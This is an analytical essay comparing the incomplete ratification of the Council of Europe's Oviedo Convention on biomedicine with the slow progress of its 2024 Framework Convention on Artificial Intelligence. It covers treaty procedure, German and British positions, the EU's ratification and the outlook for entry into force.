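# The Oviedo Convention's incomplete ratification and what it suggests for the Council of Europe's AI convention

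## The two treaties and how states join them

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states based in Strasbourg, has produced two treaties that apply human rights to a fast-moving field of technology. The first, the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Dignity* (1997), covers biology and medicine. It is usually called the Oviedo Convention, after the Spanish city where it opened for signature on 4 April 1997. The second is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (AI Convention), which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Oviedo Convention has been in force since 1999, but about a third of the organisation's members have never ratified it. The AI Convention is not in force, and by late October 2026 only the European Union had ratified it.

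The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union, though people often confuse them, partly because the EU has a body called the "European Council", where the leaders of its 27 member states meet. All 27 states also belong to the Council of Europe, according to its *Member States* page. The Council of Europe was founded in 1949. The European Convention on Human Rights is one of its treaties, and its court in Strasbourg rules on that convention. Its main decision-making body is the Committee of Ministers, which consists of the members' foreign ministers or their permanent representatives.

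The Council of Europe works through treaties, and each government decides which ones to join. The EU, by contrast, can pass laws that apply directly in its member states, as it did with its AI Act. The Council of Europe says it brings governments together to agree minimum legal standards, then monitors how well countries apply the ones they have chosen. All 46 members have ratified its convention on protecting children from sexual exploitation, according to its summary of key facts. But nothing in the system guarantees that every member will join a treaty, and one can stay in force for decades with large members outside it.

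### From adoption to entry into force

A committee of experts normally drafts a Council of Europe treaty. The Committee of Ministers asks the Parliamentary Assembly, a body of national parliamentarians, for an opinion and then votes on the text. Adoption requires two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all representatives entitled to sit, according to the Council of Europe's glossary of treaty terms. The vote makes the text final but does not commit any state to joining, not even those that voted in favour. The ministers adopted the Oviedo Convention on 19 November 1996. They adopted the AI Convention at their annual meeting on 17 May 2024, as Agence Europe reported. Both treaties opened for signature within five months of adoption.

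Next, a minister or an ambassador signs the treaty for the government to declare that the state intends to become a party. The only legal effect is that, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that governs treaties in general, the state must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it has made clear that it does not intend to join. Signing does not oblige the state to follow the treaty's rules.

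Both treaties are subject to "ratification, acceptance or approval", so a signature only qualifies a state to take this second step. The three terms refer to the same act under different national procedures. Between the two steps, a government can put the treaty to its parliament, which usually has to approve it, and change any conflicting national law. A state that has signed the Oviedo Convention but not ratified it may well require informed consent in its hospitals, but it does so under its own law.

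Ratification is a state's definitive consent to be bound by a treaty. The head of state, head of government or foreign minister issues a formal document, which the state deposits with the Council of Europe's Secretary General. A state may sign at any time after the treaty opens for signature and ratify at any time after signing, according to the Council of Europe's booklet for governments, *The Treaty Office in a Nutshell* (2009). Albania signed and ratified the Oviedo Convention on a single day in March 2011, while Finland signed on the opening day in 1997 and ratified in November 2009, according to the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025). It is therefore hard to tell whether a state that signed long ago but hasn't ratified is refusing or only delaying.

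Even ratification does not bind a state at once. A treaty needs a minimum number of ratifications before it has legal force for anyone, and the date it gains that force is called its entry into force. Slovakia was the first state to ratify the Oviedo Convention, in January 1998, but was not bound by it until almost two years later. Strictly, a "party" is a state or organisation that has consented to a treaty and for which the treaty is in force, but the word is often used more loosely. *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention*, a report by the digital policy project CADE on the EU's ratification in May 2026, called the EU "formally party" to a treaty that had not yet taken effect.

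### What the treaties require

The Oviedo Convention obliges its parties to protect the dignity and identity of all human beings, and to guarantee respect for their integrity and rights, in the application of biology and medicine. The interests of the human being prevail over the sole interest of society or science. The convention's central working rule is that doctors may carry out an intervention only with the person's free and informed consent, which the person may withdraw at any time. People have the right to know, or not to know, the information collected about their health. Other articles forbid discrimination on the basis of genetic heritage, restrict predictive genetic tests and changes to the human genome, set conditions for taking organs from living donors, and regulate medical research, including research on embryos. Parties must enable their courts to stop violations at short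 notice and must provide for sanctions and fair compensation.

The AI Convention aims to make everything done in the "lifecycle" of an AI system, from its design to its withdrawal from use, consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It applies in full to public authorities and to private bodies acting for them, while each party chooses how to deal with the risks from other private companies. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Each party must have measures on human dignity, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. It must also continually assess and reduce the risks of AI systems, provide an effective remedy to people whose rights a system has violated, and set up independent oversight. Each party reports on its progress to a conference of all the parties, starting within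 two years of joining.

The Council of Europe describes both treaties as framework conventions. A framework convention sets general principles and leaves the detailed rules to national law or to protocols, which are treaties added later. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts this with an ordinary convention, which imposes more concrete obligations and gives rights to individuals. She traces the choice for AI to a feasibility study that a Council of Europe committee published in December 2020. The committee saw three advantages in the looser form: it would avoid detailed obligations that might be premature, make states more willing to bind themselves, and avoid rigid rules that might obstruct innovation. The second is a prediction about ratification that the treaty's progress will test.

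The negotiators then moved further in that direction. Stoyanova shows from the published drafts that the first version, from June 2022, gave individuals specific entitlements, such as a right to have a human review a decision. The July 2023 version dropped most of them, and the final text refers mainly to measures that each party "shall adopt or maintain".

The Oviedo Convention began with a similar plan. In 1991 the Parliamentary Assembly recommended a main text of general principles, with protocols on specific subjects. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the protection of Human Rights* (1997) describes the resulting convention as setting out only the most important principles. Protocols on cloning, transplantation, biomedical research and genetic testing followed. The Council of Europe's *Oviedo Convention and its Protocols* page still calls the treaty a framework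 convention, though the word "framework" is not in the treaty's title.

The label fits the Oviedo Convention less well, because the treaty also contains specific prohibitions. Article 14, for example, forbids the use of medically assisted procreation to choose a future child's sex, except to avoid a serious hereditary disease linked to sex. Article 26 lets parties restrict some of the treaty's other provisions for reasons such as public safety or public health, but not Article 14. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, many states' legal systems may treat some of the treaty's provisions, particularly those on individual rights, as directly applicable, without new legislation.

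The AI Convention contains nothing as definite as that. Its closest provision to a prohibition is Article 16, which requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each party also decides what to do after its assessment, so a government could ratify the convention without banning any use of AI.

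This difference also affects how each treaty handles reservations, which are statements by which a state joins a treaty but excludes or changes a provision for itself. The Oviedo Convention permits a reservation where a law already in force in the country conflicts with a provision, as long as the state briefly describes that law. Armenia, for example, allows parents to choose a child's sex if they already have three children of the same sex. Article 14 forbids this choice, so Armenia ratified in October 2025 with a reservation that keeps the article from applying to its assisted reproduction services. A state cannot make a reservation after it has ratified, or for a law that it hopes to pass later.

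The AI Convention allows only one reservation, which is for federal states. A federal state may take on the obligations in a way that respects the division of powers between its central government and its regions, provided that the treaty still applies to the central government. This is much stricter than the Oviedo rule, but the difference may matter little in practice, since a treaty made up of general duties is less likely to conflict with national laws.

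### Thresholds and dates

The final clauses of the two treaties follow nearly the same model.

| | Oviedo Convention (Article 33) | AI Convention (Article 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratifications needed | Five | Five |
| Minimum from Council of Europe member states | Four | Three |
| Whose ratifications count | States | Signatories, including the EU |
| Entry into force | First day of the month after a further three months | First day of the month after a further three months |

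As the third row shows, the treaties differ in whose ratifications count towards the five. The Oviedo Convention was open to the European Community, the EU's forerunner, but only states could count. Under the AI Convention any signatory counts, so the EU's ratification is one of the five, though not one of the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. Three member states and one country from outside Europe could supply the rest. Canada and Japan had both signed by the time Stoyanova wrote. Both thresholds are low for an organisation of 46 members, so a treaty can be in force with very few parties.

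By November 1998, Slovakia, San Marino, Greece and Slovenia had ratified the Oviedo Convention. All four were member states, so the treaty needed only one more ratification to reach the required five. Denmark ratified it on 10 August 1999. Under the date rule, the three-month wait ended on 10 November, and the treaty took effect for all five states on the first day of the next month, 1 December 1999. This was a little under two years and eight months after it had opened for signature.

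The same calculation applies to each state that ratifies later. Spain ratified on 1 September 1999, three weeks after Denmark. Its three months ended on 1 December, so the treaty bound Spain from 1 January 2000. The wait is always between three and four months, depending on the day of the month. The Council of Europe's *Guide to procedures applicable to the daily management of acts* (2020) states that a ratification deposited on any day in January takes effect on 1 May. If the AI Convention met its threshold in January 2027, it would enter into force on 1 May 2027.

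The two treaties come from the same organisation, follow almost the same procedure and are open to largely the same states. The Oviedo Convention has also been in force for more than a quarter of a century, so its record is an obvious basis for predicting which states will join the AI convention. But the texts differ in how much they forbid, and a state's reasons for staying out of a treaty on medicine may not apply to one on AI. It is therefore unclear whether the older treaty's record can support such a prediction.

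## Who stayed out of the Oviedo Convention, and why

Thirty-one of the 46 members have ratified the Oviedo Convention, according to the Council of Europe's chart of 14 November 2025. Six have signed it but not ratified: Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden and Ukraine. Nine have done neither: Austria, Azerbaijan, Belgium, Germany, Ireland, Liechtenstein, Malta, Monaco and the United Kingdom. (The title of the Council of Europe's *Armenia becomes the 30th state to ratify the Oviedo Convention* (2025) is one short, since the chart gives ratification dates for 31 states.)

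The count seems not to have changed in 2026. In July the Dutch government's Treaty Database page, *Convention for the protection of human rights and dignity of the human*, still listed the same 31 parties and six unratified signatures. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) for September has no entry for the convention, and neither do the lists for October and November.

The absentees include five of the Council of Europe's eight most populous members (Germany, the United Kingdom, Italy, Poland and Ukraine) and ten of the EU's 27 states. The chart also has blank rows for the European Community and for six countries outside the organisation, among them the United States, Canada and Japan.

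### The pace of ratification

| Years | States ratifying | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2001 | 10 | 10 |
| 2002–2004 | 9 | 19 |
| 2005–2008 | 3 | 22 |
| 2009–2011 | 7 | 29 |
| 2012–2022 | 0 | 29 |
| 2023–2025 | 2 | 31 |

Eleven of the first nineteen states to ratify were former communist countries. A second, smaller wave began in 2009 and ended with France on 13 December 2011. No other state ratified for eleven and a half years, until Andorra in June 2023. Armenia followed in October 2025.

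The dates also suggest that the six states that have signed but not ratified are more likely to stay out than to ratify late. Of the 21 states that signed on the opening day, 17 eventually ratified, some after long delays. France took 14 years and eight months, the longest of any party, but all six remaining signatories have now waited much longer. Even Ukraine, the last of them to sign, did so in March 2002. Since 2011 no state with an old signature has ratified. The two recent parties, Andorra and Armenia, both signed after 2020 and ratified within two years.

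Their parliaments did not necessarily reject the treaty. Italy's parliament authorised ratification in Law No. 145 of 28 March 2001, but the chart still has no ratification date for Italy because the government has not deposited the required document in Strasbourg.

### Germany and research on people who cannot consent

Germany abstained when the ministers' deputies adopted the convention, as its government confirmed in *Bio-Medizin-Konvention und fremdnützige Eingriffe an einwilligungsunfähigen Menschen* (1997), a written answer to members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament. Most of the German dispute was about Article 17, which governs medical research on people who cannot give valid consent, such as young children, patients in a coma and people with advanced dementia.

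Article 17(1) has the ordinary rule, under which such research must promise a real and direct benefit to the health of the person taking part. Article 17(2) adds an exception. A state may, if it wishes, allow research without direct benefit to that person. The German government went through the conditions for the exception in January 1998, in the Bundestag's *Schutz einwilligungsunfähiger Menschen bei Forschungsvorhaben* (1998):

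1. The results must be capable of helping other people in the same age group, or with the same illness, disorder or condition.
2. Researchers must be unable to do the study on people who can consent. A study on children therefore has to concern children's illnesses, and a dementia study can include patients who have lost the capacity to consent only if researchers could not have done the work while the patients still had it.
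3. The study may involve no more than minimal risk and minimal burden.
4. The person's legal representative must consent freely, after a proper explanation.
5. The person must not object. An objection overrides the representative's consent.
6. An independent body, normally an ethics committee with members from several disciplines, must have approved the project on scientific and ethical grounds.

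The third condition is the hardest to define, and the government gave examples. Samples of urine, blood or saliva count as minimal if doctors take them during tests that the patient needs anyway, or reuse what is left over. Procedures that do not enter the body, such as weighing, measuring, questioning or observing someone, often count too. On this reading, Article 17(2) covers a fairly narrow range of research. It excludes any study that would help neither the participant nor others in the participant's group.

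The government also explained that many patients in paediatrics, emergency medicine and parts of psychiatry cannot legally consent, so a ban without the exception would leave doctors with little evidence on how to treat them. Its main example was childhood leukaemia. In the mid-1960s only a fraction of children with the disease survived, and by 1998 treatments developed in Germany cured three quarters of them. This example supports research on children in general better than it supports Article 17(2), since a child in a leukaemia trial may well benefit directly. Another of its examples, lung function tests on healthy children to give doctors reference values for children with asthma, fits the article better.

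### The critics' case

More than fifty members of the Bundestag, from several parties, had asked the questions that the government answered in January 1998. In their preface they objected that the limits in Article 17(2) were very loosely worded, and they referred to Germany's justified sensitivity on the subject, which goes back to Nazi doctors' experiments on prisoners and patients. The Social Democrats and the Greens had made the link explicit in a draft resolution of October 1996, the Bundestag's *Entschließungsantrag* (1996). They considered the convention unfit to sign as long as it violated the Nuremberg Code, the rules on human experiments that came out of the trial of those doctors in 1947. The Code's first rule requires the subject's own voluntary consent, so a legal representative's consent cannot satisfy it, however small the risk.

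This is an objection of principle, so a stricter "minimal risk" test would not resolve it. Disability organisations, by contrast, complained that "minimal risk" and "minimal burden" were too vague to protect anyone, which better drafting could in theory have fixed.

German doctors were divided. In May 1997 the German Medical Assembly, the profession's annual parliament, objected to research for the benefit of others on people unable to consent, and to unclear wording in the convention that it thought open to abuse. A few weeks earlier, the central ethics commission at the German Medical Association had published a statement on the same kind of research, which the left-wing PDS group in the Bundestag read as a veiled plea to permit it.

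The doctors' assembly wanted Germany to ratify only with reservations to six articles, including Article 17. The government replied that this was legally impossible, because a reservation requires a national law that falls short of the treaty, and German law matched or exceeded the treaty on all six articles. The government supposed that the doctors really wanted to keep Germany's existing protections, which Article 27 already guaranteed.

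Article 27 lets any party give people wider protection than the convention requires. The German government repeatedly relied on it to argue that Germany could join, keep its stricter rules on research and add new ones, and would have to change its law only where that law gave less protection than the treaty. This answer is legally strong, because Article 17(2) does not oblige any party to permit anything. The DRZE's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine*, a page by a German reference centre for ethics in the life sciences, reports that most ethicists and legal experts consider the far-reaching criticism of the convention incorrect.

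But the Social Democrats and the Greens had also argued that countries compete to host research, so those with stricter rules would come under pressure to relax them once a treaty with the authority of a human rights convention had approved a lower standard. They called this a "slide effect". Article 27 allows a state to keep stricter rules, but it cannot ensure that the state will still have the political will to do so.

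The argument is less clearly a reason for Germany to stay out, since other countries would adopt the lower standard and compete on it whether or not Germany joined. It was a better reason to demand a stricter text while negotiations were still open, as the two parties did in October 1996. They also wanted a ban on patenting human genes, rules on passing on the results of genetic tests, and a right for individuals to take violations of the convention to the court in Strasbourg.

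### What Germany changed in 2016

The fear of a slide can be compared with what happened later. In January 2013 the Bundestag passed a resolution on keeping the requirement that research on adults unable to consent must benefit them directly. The following year the EU adopted Regulation 536/2014 on clinical trials of medicines. The regulation permits research on people who cannot consent even if it benefits only the patient group, as the medical lawyer Taupitz told the health committee in *Stellungnahme zur Anhörung des Ausschusses für Gesundheit des Deutschen Bundestages*.

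Germany could still have kept its own ban. The health ministry's first draft of the implementing law, from November 2015, kept it, and a cross-party amendment published by the Bundestag in 2016 would have restored that version. Members voted on 9 November 2016 without party discipline, and every party had supporters and opponents of the change, according to the Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, a group critical of genetic technology that opposed it. Churches and disability organisations had campaigned against the change and got the vote postponed, but the majority voted to allow an exception to the ban.

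The exception is narrow. The Bundesgesundheitsministerium (2016), the federal health ministry, stressed that research of this kind on adults unable to consent remained forbidden in principle. Under the wording in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Vierten Gesetzes zur Änderung arzneimittelrechtlicher und anderer Vorschriften* (2016), it is possible only if the person agreed in writing beforehand, as an adult still able to consent, after a doctor had explained the research. The exception could therefore cover someone who agreed in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease, but not someone with a severe intellectual disability from birth.

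German law therefore moved in the direction the critics had predicted in 1996, even though Germany stayed out of the Oviedo Convention. The immediate cause was an EU regulation that would have applied to Germany whether or not it had joined. It is harder to establish whether competition for research also played a part. German law on drug trials with adults is still stricter than Article 17(2) of the convention, because it now requires the patient's own consent where Article 17(2) accepts a representative's. Article 27 would let Germany keep that rule if it joined.

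### Still undecided in 2024

In September 1997 the German government wrote that it was still forming its opinion on the research questions. More than ten years after the first draft of the convention appeared, a Bundestag commission of inquiry took the matter to a public forum in Tübingen. The Bundestag's archive records the forum's title as a question about whether Germany should sign now.

In February 2024 the German government was still using almost the same words as in 1997. In the Bundestag's *Bericht der Bundesregierung zum Stand der Unterzeichnung und Ratifizierung europäischer Abkommen* (2024), a regular government report on the Council of Europe treaties that Germany has and has not joined, the government said its opinion-forming on the Oviedo Convention was "still not concluded" because disability organisations had criticised Article 17 and parliament had made no decision pointing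 either way.

In the report, the German government lists the Oviedo Convention among the treaties it is still examining. A separate section covers treaties Germany does not intend to join, such as a 1958 agreement on exchanging television films. Absence from a Council of Europe treaty is fairly ordinary for Germany, which had not signed 38 of the 226 in the report, but it is unusual for ministers to have examined the same treaty for more than a quarter of a century. They have been waiting for guidance from parliament, and in January 1998 they wanted a public parliamentary debate before deciding. The Bundestag held a free vote on the underlying research question in 2016, but that vote concerned medicines law and did not change the convention's status in Germany.

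### The United Kingdom's official answers

British ministers have never explained their position in as much detail. They have given their reasons mostly in short written answers to members of parliament, and those reasons have changed over the years.

Less than a month before the convention opened for signature, Lord Ashbourne asked whether the United Kingdom would sign. Baroness Cumberlege, a health minister, answered that the government was "still considering the implications", according to Hansard (1997), the parliamentary record. Three years later, in Hansard (2000), Yvette Cooper described a more specific difficulty. The convention covered some matters that the government in London still controlled, such as embryo research, and others that now belonged to the devolved administrations in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, such as consent to treatment. The government was considering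 how to proceed "in the light of devolution".

By May 2002 the emphasis had moved again. Hazel Blears told parliament that many of the issues were still being debated in the country and that the government wanted to see the conclusions first (Hansard, 2002). In March 2004 Melanie Johnson replied that domestic policy was "still to be resolved" after consultations (Hansard, 2004). The last of these answers, from 2015, was to a member of the House of Lords who had asked why the United Kingdom had not signed or ratified the convention, and whether it intended to (Parallel Parliament, 2015). The department cited complex issues, a mixture of legislation and common law, and devolution, and noted that several other EU states had not joined either. It did not say whether the United Kingdom intended to join.

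Devolution cannot be the original reason, because the devolved parliament and assemblies did not exist when the government first held back in 1997. It did make joining more complicated, since ministers would have had to coordinate several administrations, but a government keen to join could have managed that. Waiting for domestic debates to finish is a more plausible reason for 2002 and 2004 than for 2015. The answers from Conservative, Labour and coalition governments suggest that joining was never a priority for any of them. None of the ministers described a provision that the UK could not accept.

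### The reason scholars give

To explain why the United Kingdom stayed out, legal scholars usually point to Article 18(2), which prohibits the creation of human embryos for research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 allows researchers to create embryos for this purpose under a licence, so British law conflicted with the convention from the day it opened for signature.

The conflict is real, but the explanation remains an inference about the government's motives. None of the five answers gives it. Cooper came closest in 2000, when she mentioned embryo research, but only as an example of a matter reserved to London. The United Kingdom could also have ratified with a reservation to Article 18(2), because the 1990 Act was already in force. Armenia later did this for its law on choosing a child's sex. The ban therefore did not prevent the United Kingdom from joining, though it may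 have made the treaty unattractive, and a government might not have wanted to draw attention to opting out of one of the best-known prohibitions in a human rights convention.

If the scholars are right, German critics thought the convention permitted too much, while the United Kingdom thought it prohibited too much. Article 18 is the clearest example. Its first paragraph requires "adequate protection" for embryos in countries that allow research on them, and in 1996 the Social Democrats and the Greens complained that this did not clearly rule out research that destroys embryos. Its second paragraph, however, was too strict for British law. The negotiators could not have satisfied both sides by making the article stricter or looser. A stricter version might have won over some German critics, but it would have widened the conflict with British law.

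Germany could have joined the convention and kept its stricter rules under Article 27, and the United Kingdom could have kept its more permissive ones through a reservation. Neither country joined, and neither government appears to have formally decided against joining. The convention has no closing date for signatures, so they have never had to decide.

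## How far the AI Convention has come

On 23 October 2026, the AI Convention had 21 signatories and one ratification, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. It needs five ratifications to enter into force. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, but no state had done so. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

| Signed | Council of Europe members | Others |
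|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom | EU, Israel, United States |
| November 2024 to December 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Liechtenstein, Montenegro, Switzerland, Ukraine | Canada, Japan, Uruguay |
| January to June 2026 | Albania, Armenia, North Macedonia | None |

The 15 Council of Europe members in the table are all outside the EU. Of the organisation's 19 non-EU members, only Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not signed. If the EU's signature counts for its 27 states, the signatures cover 42 of the 46 members. The Council of Europe counts in roughly this way in a leaflet that lists 21 signatories "including all G7 members", although France, Germany and Italy, which are in the G7, have not signed themselves.

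Some web pages report much more progress than this. In an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, Werner (2024) announced that the treaty had enough ratifications, including those of the United Kingdom, France and Norway, and would enter into force on 1 November 2025. The register shows no ratification by any of the three, and France has not signed the treaty.

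### The two treaties at the same age

The Oviedo Convention started faster.

| | Oviedo Convention | AI Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 4 April 1997 | 5 September 2024 |
| Signatures on the opening day | 21 | 10 |
| First ratification | After nine months (Slovakia) | After 20 months (EU) |
| Ratifications after 25 months | Four | One |
| Fifth ratification | After 28 months (Denmark) | Not yet reached |

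The Oviedo Convention still had four ratifications after 27 months, the age the AI Convention reached in early December 2026. The AI Convention could in theory still catch up, entering into force at almost exactly the same age as the Oviedo Convention, if four more signatories ratified by the end of January 2027. But that would take four ratifications in about three months from the October count, after only one in the first two years.

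The number of signatures understates the AI Convention's early support. Finland, France and other EU states signed the Oviedo Convention individually on its opening day, whereas the EU signed the AI Convention once on behalf of all 27 of its members on the day it opened. Seven other Council of Europe member states also signed that day, so the signatures covered 34 of the Council's 46 members.

The EU's role also distorts the ratification figures. Four of the first five states to ratify the Oviedo Convention, all but San Marino, are now EU members. Under the arrangement the EU has chosen for the AI convention, those four would not have ratified separately. The EU's ratification therefore brought in many states at once, but it also means that most Council of Europe members cannot count individually towards the ratifications needed to bring the treaty into force.

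### How the EU joined on behalf of 27 states

The EU's member governments take such decisions in the Council of the European Union, which is separate from both the Council of Europe and the European Council. In November 2022 they authorised the European Commission, the EU's executive, to negotiate the convention. They approved its signature in *Council Decision (EU) 2024/2218* (2024), a week before the ceremony in Vilnius.

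EU ratification took another 20 months. The Commission proposed it in June 2025. The European Parliament gave its required consent in a short resolution on 11 March 2026, with 455 votes in favour, 101 against and 74 abstentions, according to its summary of the file. EU governments gave final approval on 21 April, and the EU ratified on 15 May at a meeting of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, the capital of Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

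The main legal question was whether the EU should join alone, in an "EU only" agreement, or alongside its member states, in a "mixed" one. Mixed agreements are common where a treaty covers some matters that the EU controls and others that its member states control, and every national parliament must usually approve them as well.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) argued that the EU had exclusive power to join the convention, and so for an EU-only agreement. Under Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU alone may conclude an international agreement if doing so "may affect common rules or alter their scope". The proposal cited rulings of the EU's Court of Justice to show that this can happen when EU law already covers most of a treaty's subject. According to the Commission, the convention and the AI Act both apply in principle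 to public bodies and private companies and leave out national security, military uses and much research, and the convention's general duties largely overlap with the Act's more detailed ones.

The governments accepted this reasoning. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) adds that other EU laws complement the AI Act, including those on discrimination, data protection, online platforms and political advertising. It concludes that "only the Union should become a party to the Convention". The decision rests on Article 114, the single-market article that is also the AI Act's main legal basis. The Commission's proposal explained that this allowed the governments to decide by qualified majority, a weighted vote in which no single state has a veto.

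### Are the 27 states bound?

Under Article 216(2) of the EU treaty cited above, agreements that the EU concludes bind its institutions and its member states. Neither of the two Council decisions states outright that this will apply to the convention. Once the convention is in force, EU law will require Germany to respect it without a German signature or a vote in the Bundestag, but Germany will not be a party in its own right.

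The EU declared when it ratified that the convention applies to its territory "with regard to the competence of the Union", so the ratification reaches only as far as the EU's own powers. National security remains each state's responsibility, but the convention does not require parties to cover that anyway.

In practice the 27 governments may have little new to do. The Council of the European Union decided that the EU would implement the convention exclusively through the AI Act and other EU law, and the AI Act already applies directly in the member states unless it provides otherwise. Because the EU passed the AI Act before it joined the treaty, ratification was easier but probably changes little inside the EU.

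Germany's position on the AI Convention is therefore quite different from its position on the Oviedo Convention, which it has been examining since the 1990s. No EU state has signed the AI Convention separately, so the lack of a German signature does not show that Germany objects. Germany took part in the decision through the Council of the European Union, and the outcome does not depend on whether the Bundestag considers the subject.

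### When the EU and its states share the power to join

EU involvement does not always speed up ratification. In 2014 the Council of Europe opened the Convention on the Manipulation of Sports Competitions, a treaty against match-fixing, for signature. It deals with betting, sport and criminal law, which fall partly under EU powers and partly under national ones, so the EU and its member states were expected to join together. Malta, where many online betting companies are based, objected to the treaty's definition of illegal sports betting, which covers any bet not allowed by the law where the customer lives. The dispute held up the EU's participation for years, and several member states delayed their own ratifications during it. Others, including Portugal and Italy, went ahead, and the treaty entered into force in 2019 without the EU.

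The AI Convention avoided that problem because the EU claimed exclusive power over it. But EU states could still join separately later, depending on how many votes the EU gets in the Conference of the Parties, the body that will oversee the treaty. The EU wants 27, one for each of its states. If it fails to get them, the Council of the European Union wants the European Commission to propose letting the states join alongside the EU, so that the EU's side has votes that reflect its weight in the organisation. In a statement on the 2024 signing decision, the Commission promised only to "consider other appropriate courses of action".

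This fallback is unlikely to help the treaty enter into force. The parties will settle the voting rules by consensus within 12 months after entry into force, so the EU will not know until then whether it has its 27 votes. Because the rules require consensus, a country such as the United Kingdom, if it had ratified by then, could refuse to let the EU cast 27 votes to its one.

### Four more ratifications

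The convention needs four more ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. As long as EU states don't join individually, those three must come from the 19 members outside the EU, 15 of which have signed. The fourth could come from another of these members or from Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States or Uruguay. If all five of those countries ratified, the treaty would have six ratifications but still not be in force, because none would be from a member state.

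The threshold does not depend on the size of the countries, so Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino could supply all three member ratifications. The treaty would then bind the EU, three very small states and one other country, so entry into force alone would be weak evidence of its reach. Ratification by the United Kingdom, Switzerland or Norway would be a better sign that the treaty was gaining support beyond the EU.

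### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom signed on the opening day. The government announced that it would work with regulators, the devolved administrations and local authorities "as the Convention is ratified", which suggests it expected to ratify. Since then, ministers have repeatedly declined to say when.

In the House of Lords on 3 February 2026, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked when Britain would ratify the AI convention. Lord Leong, answering for the government, listed the international organisations Britain works with, including the Council of Europe, but mentioned neither ratification nor a date (Hansard, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026).

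Three weeks later Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, gave parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights a fuller answer, transcribed in its *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, asked him whether anything prevented ratification. Narayan saw "no significant obstacles", because the convention mostly requires countries to apply their existing human rights rules to AI, but he called the work needed "pretty extensive". Swayne then asked how the government would deal with private companies that do not act for public authorities. Narayan said it was still working out how to fit the commitment to British regulation, which is organised by sector, and that any extension of scope was "still an open question".

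In a written answer in March, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a government spokesperson, said Britain "will implement the Convention" through its existing human rights framework and sector regulators, according to Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2026). On 23 June Clement-Jones asked her directly for a date. She again gave none, replying that the convention was flexible, created no new human rights obligations and left states broad discretion over how to apply it, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

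These answers are more favourable than the ones British ministers gave on the Oviedo Convention, and none expresses doubt about whether Britain should join. But they are not very consistent. If the convention adds no human rights obligations and existing regulators can apply it, it is not obvious why ratification should require such extensive work. Narayan attributed this to the treaty's "sweeping scope", which is plausible because officials would have to check the law in every sector where public bodies use AI. The government may also simply not consider ratification urgent. The answers do not make clear which explanation is right. British ratification in the next few months would be surprising.

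### Switzerland, Norway and Ukraine

Switzerland has the clearest timetable. Albert Rösti, a member of its government, signed the convention in Strasbourg on 27 March 2025, and the country intends to bring it into Swiss law. According to *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI* (Burkhalter, 2026), the justice ministry is to work with the ministries for foreign affairs and communications to prepare a draft for public consultation by the end of 2026. The changes would mainly concern public authorities and would be specific to each sector where possible, with general rules only in central areas such as data protection.

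Swiss officials have started on the details. In its preparatory papers, *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025), the federal justice office (Bundesamt für Justiz) invited participants to a workshop on implementation on 27 October 2025. This is a stronger sign of intent than a minister's general assurance. But Switzerland still has far to go, because the consultation draft comes before the government's final bill and the parliamentary debate. Even if the ministries meet their deadline, Switzerland is unlikely to be among the next four to ratify unless the others are slow too.

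Norway signed on the opening day and Ukraine on 15 May 2025. They are the only states to have attached declarations on how they would deal with private companies. Ukraine also declared that the convention would not apply to its territory under Russian occupation until it regained full control there. The declarations suggest that, before signing, both governments had considered how the treaty would work in their countries. But neither government committed in them to ratify by a particular date, and Ukraine signed the Oviedo Convention long ago without ratifying it, which is a reason for caution about whether its signature of the AI convention will lead to ratification.

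### Canada, Japan and the United States

Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025, but neither had ratified by late October 2026. Either could supply the one remaining ratification that does not have to come from a member state.

The United States matters more for the treaty's influence than for its entry into force, because many of the largest AI developers are American. The Biden administration signed the convention four months before it left office. A formal treaty normally needs the consent of two thirds of the US Senate, which is hard to get even when the president wants it. In the Lords debate of June 2026, Lord Brooke of Alverthorpe said the Americans would rather lead the world in AI than regulate it internationally. That is a British politician's impression, but it is consistent with the fact that the United States has taken no further formal step in the more than two years since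 it signed.

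## Does the Oviedo record predict the AI Convention's?

The case for treating the Oviedo Convention's history as a warning about the AI Convention rests on three premises:

1. States stayed out of the Oviedo Convention because its specific rules clashed with their own laws.
2. The AI Convention puts the same obstacle in their way.
3. A treaty that important states have not joined has little effect.

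If all three are true, the AI Convention will probably have lasting gaps in its membership, and those gaps will matter. Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form. The Council of Europe's *Recommendations for common ethical standards for trustworthy AI* connects the Oviedo Convention with AI, but in medical practice. It suggests using the convention's rule of informed consent as a basis for standards on how doctors explain an AI system's recommendations to patients.

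### Did national laws keep states out?

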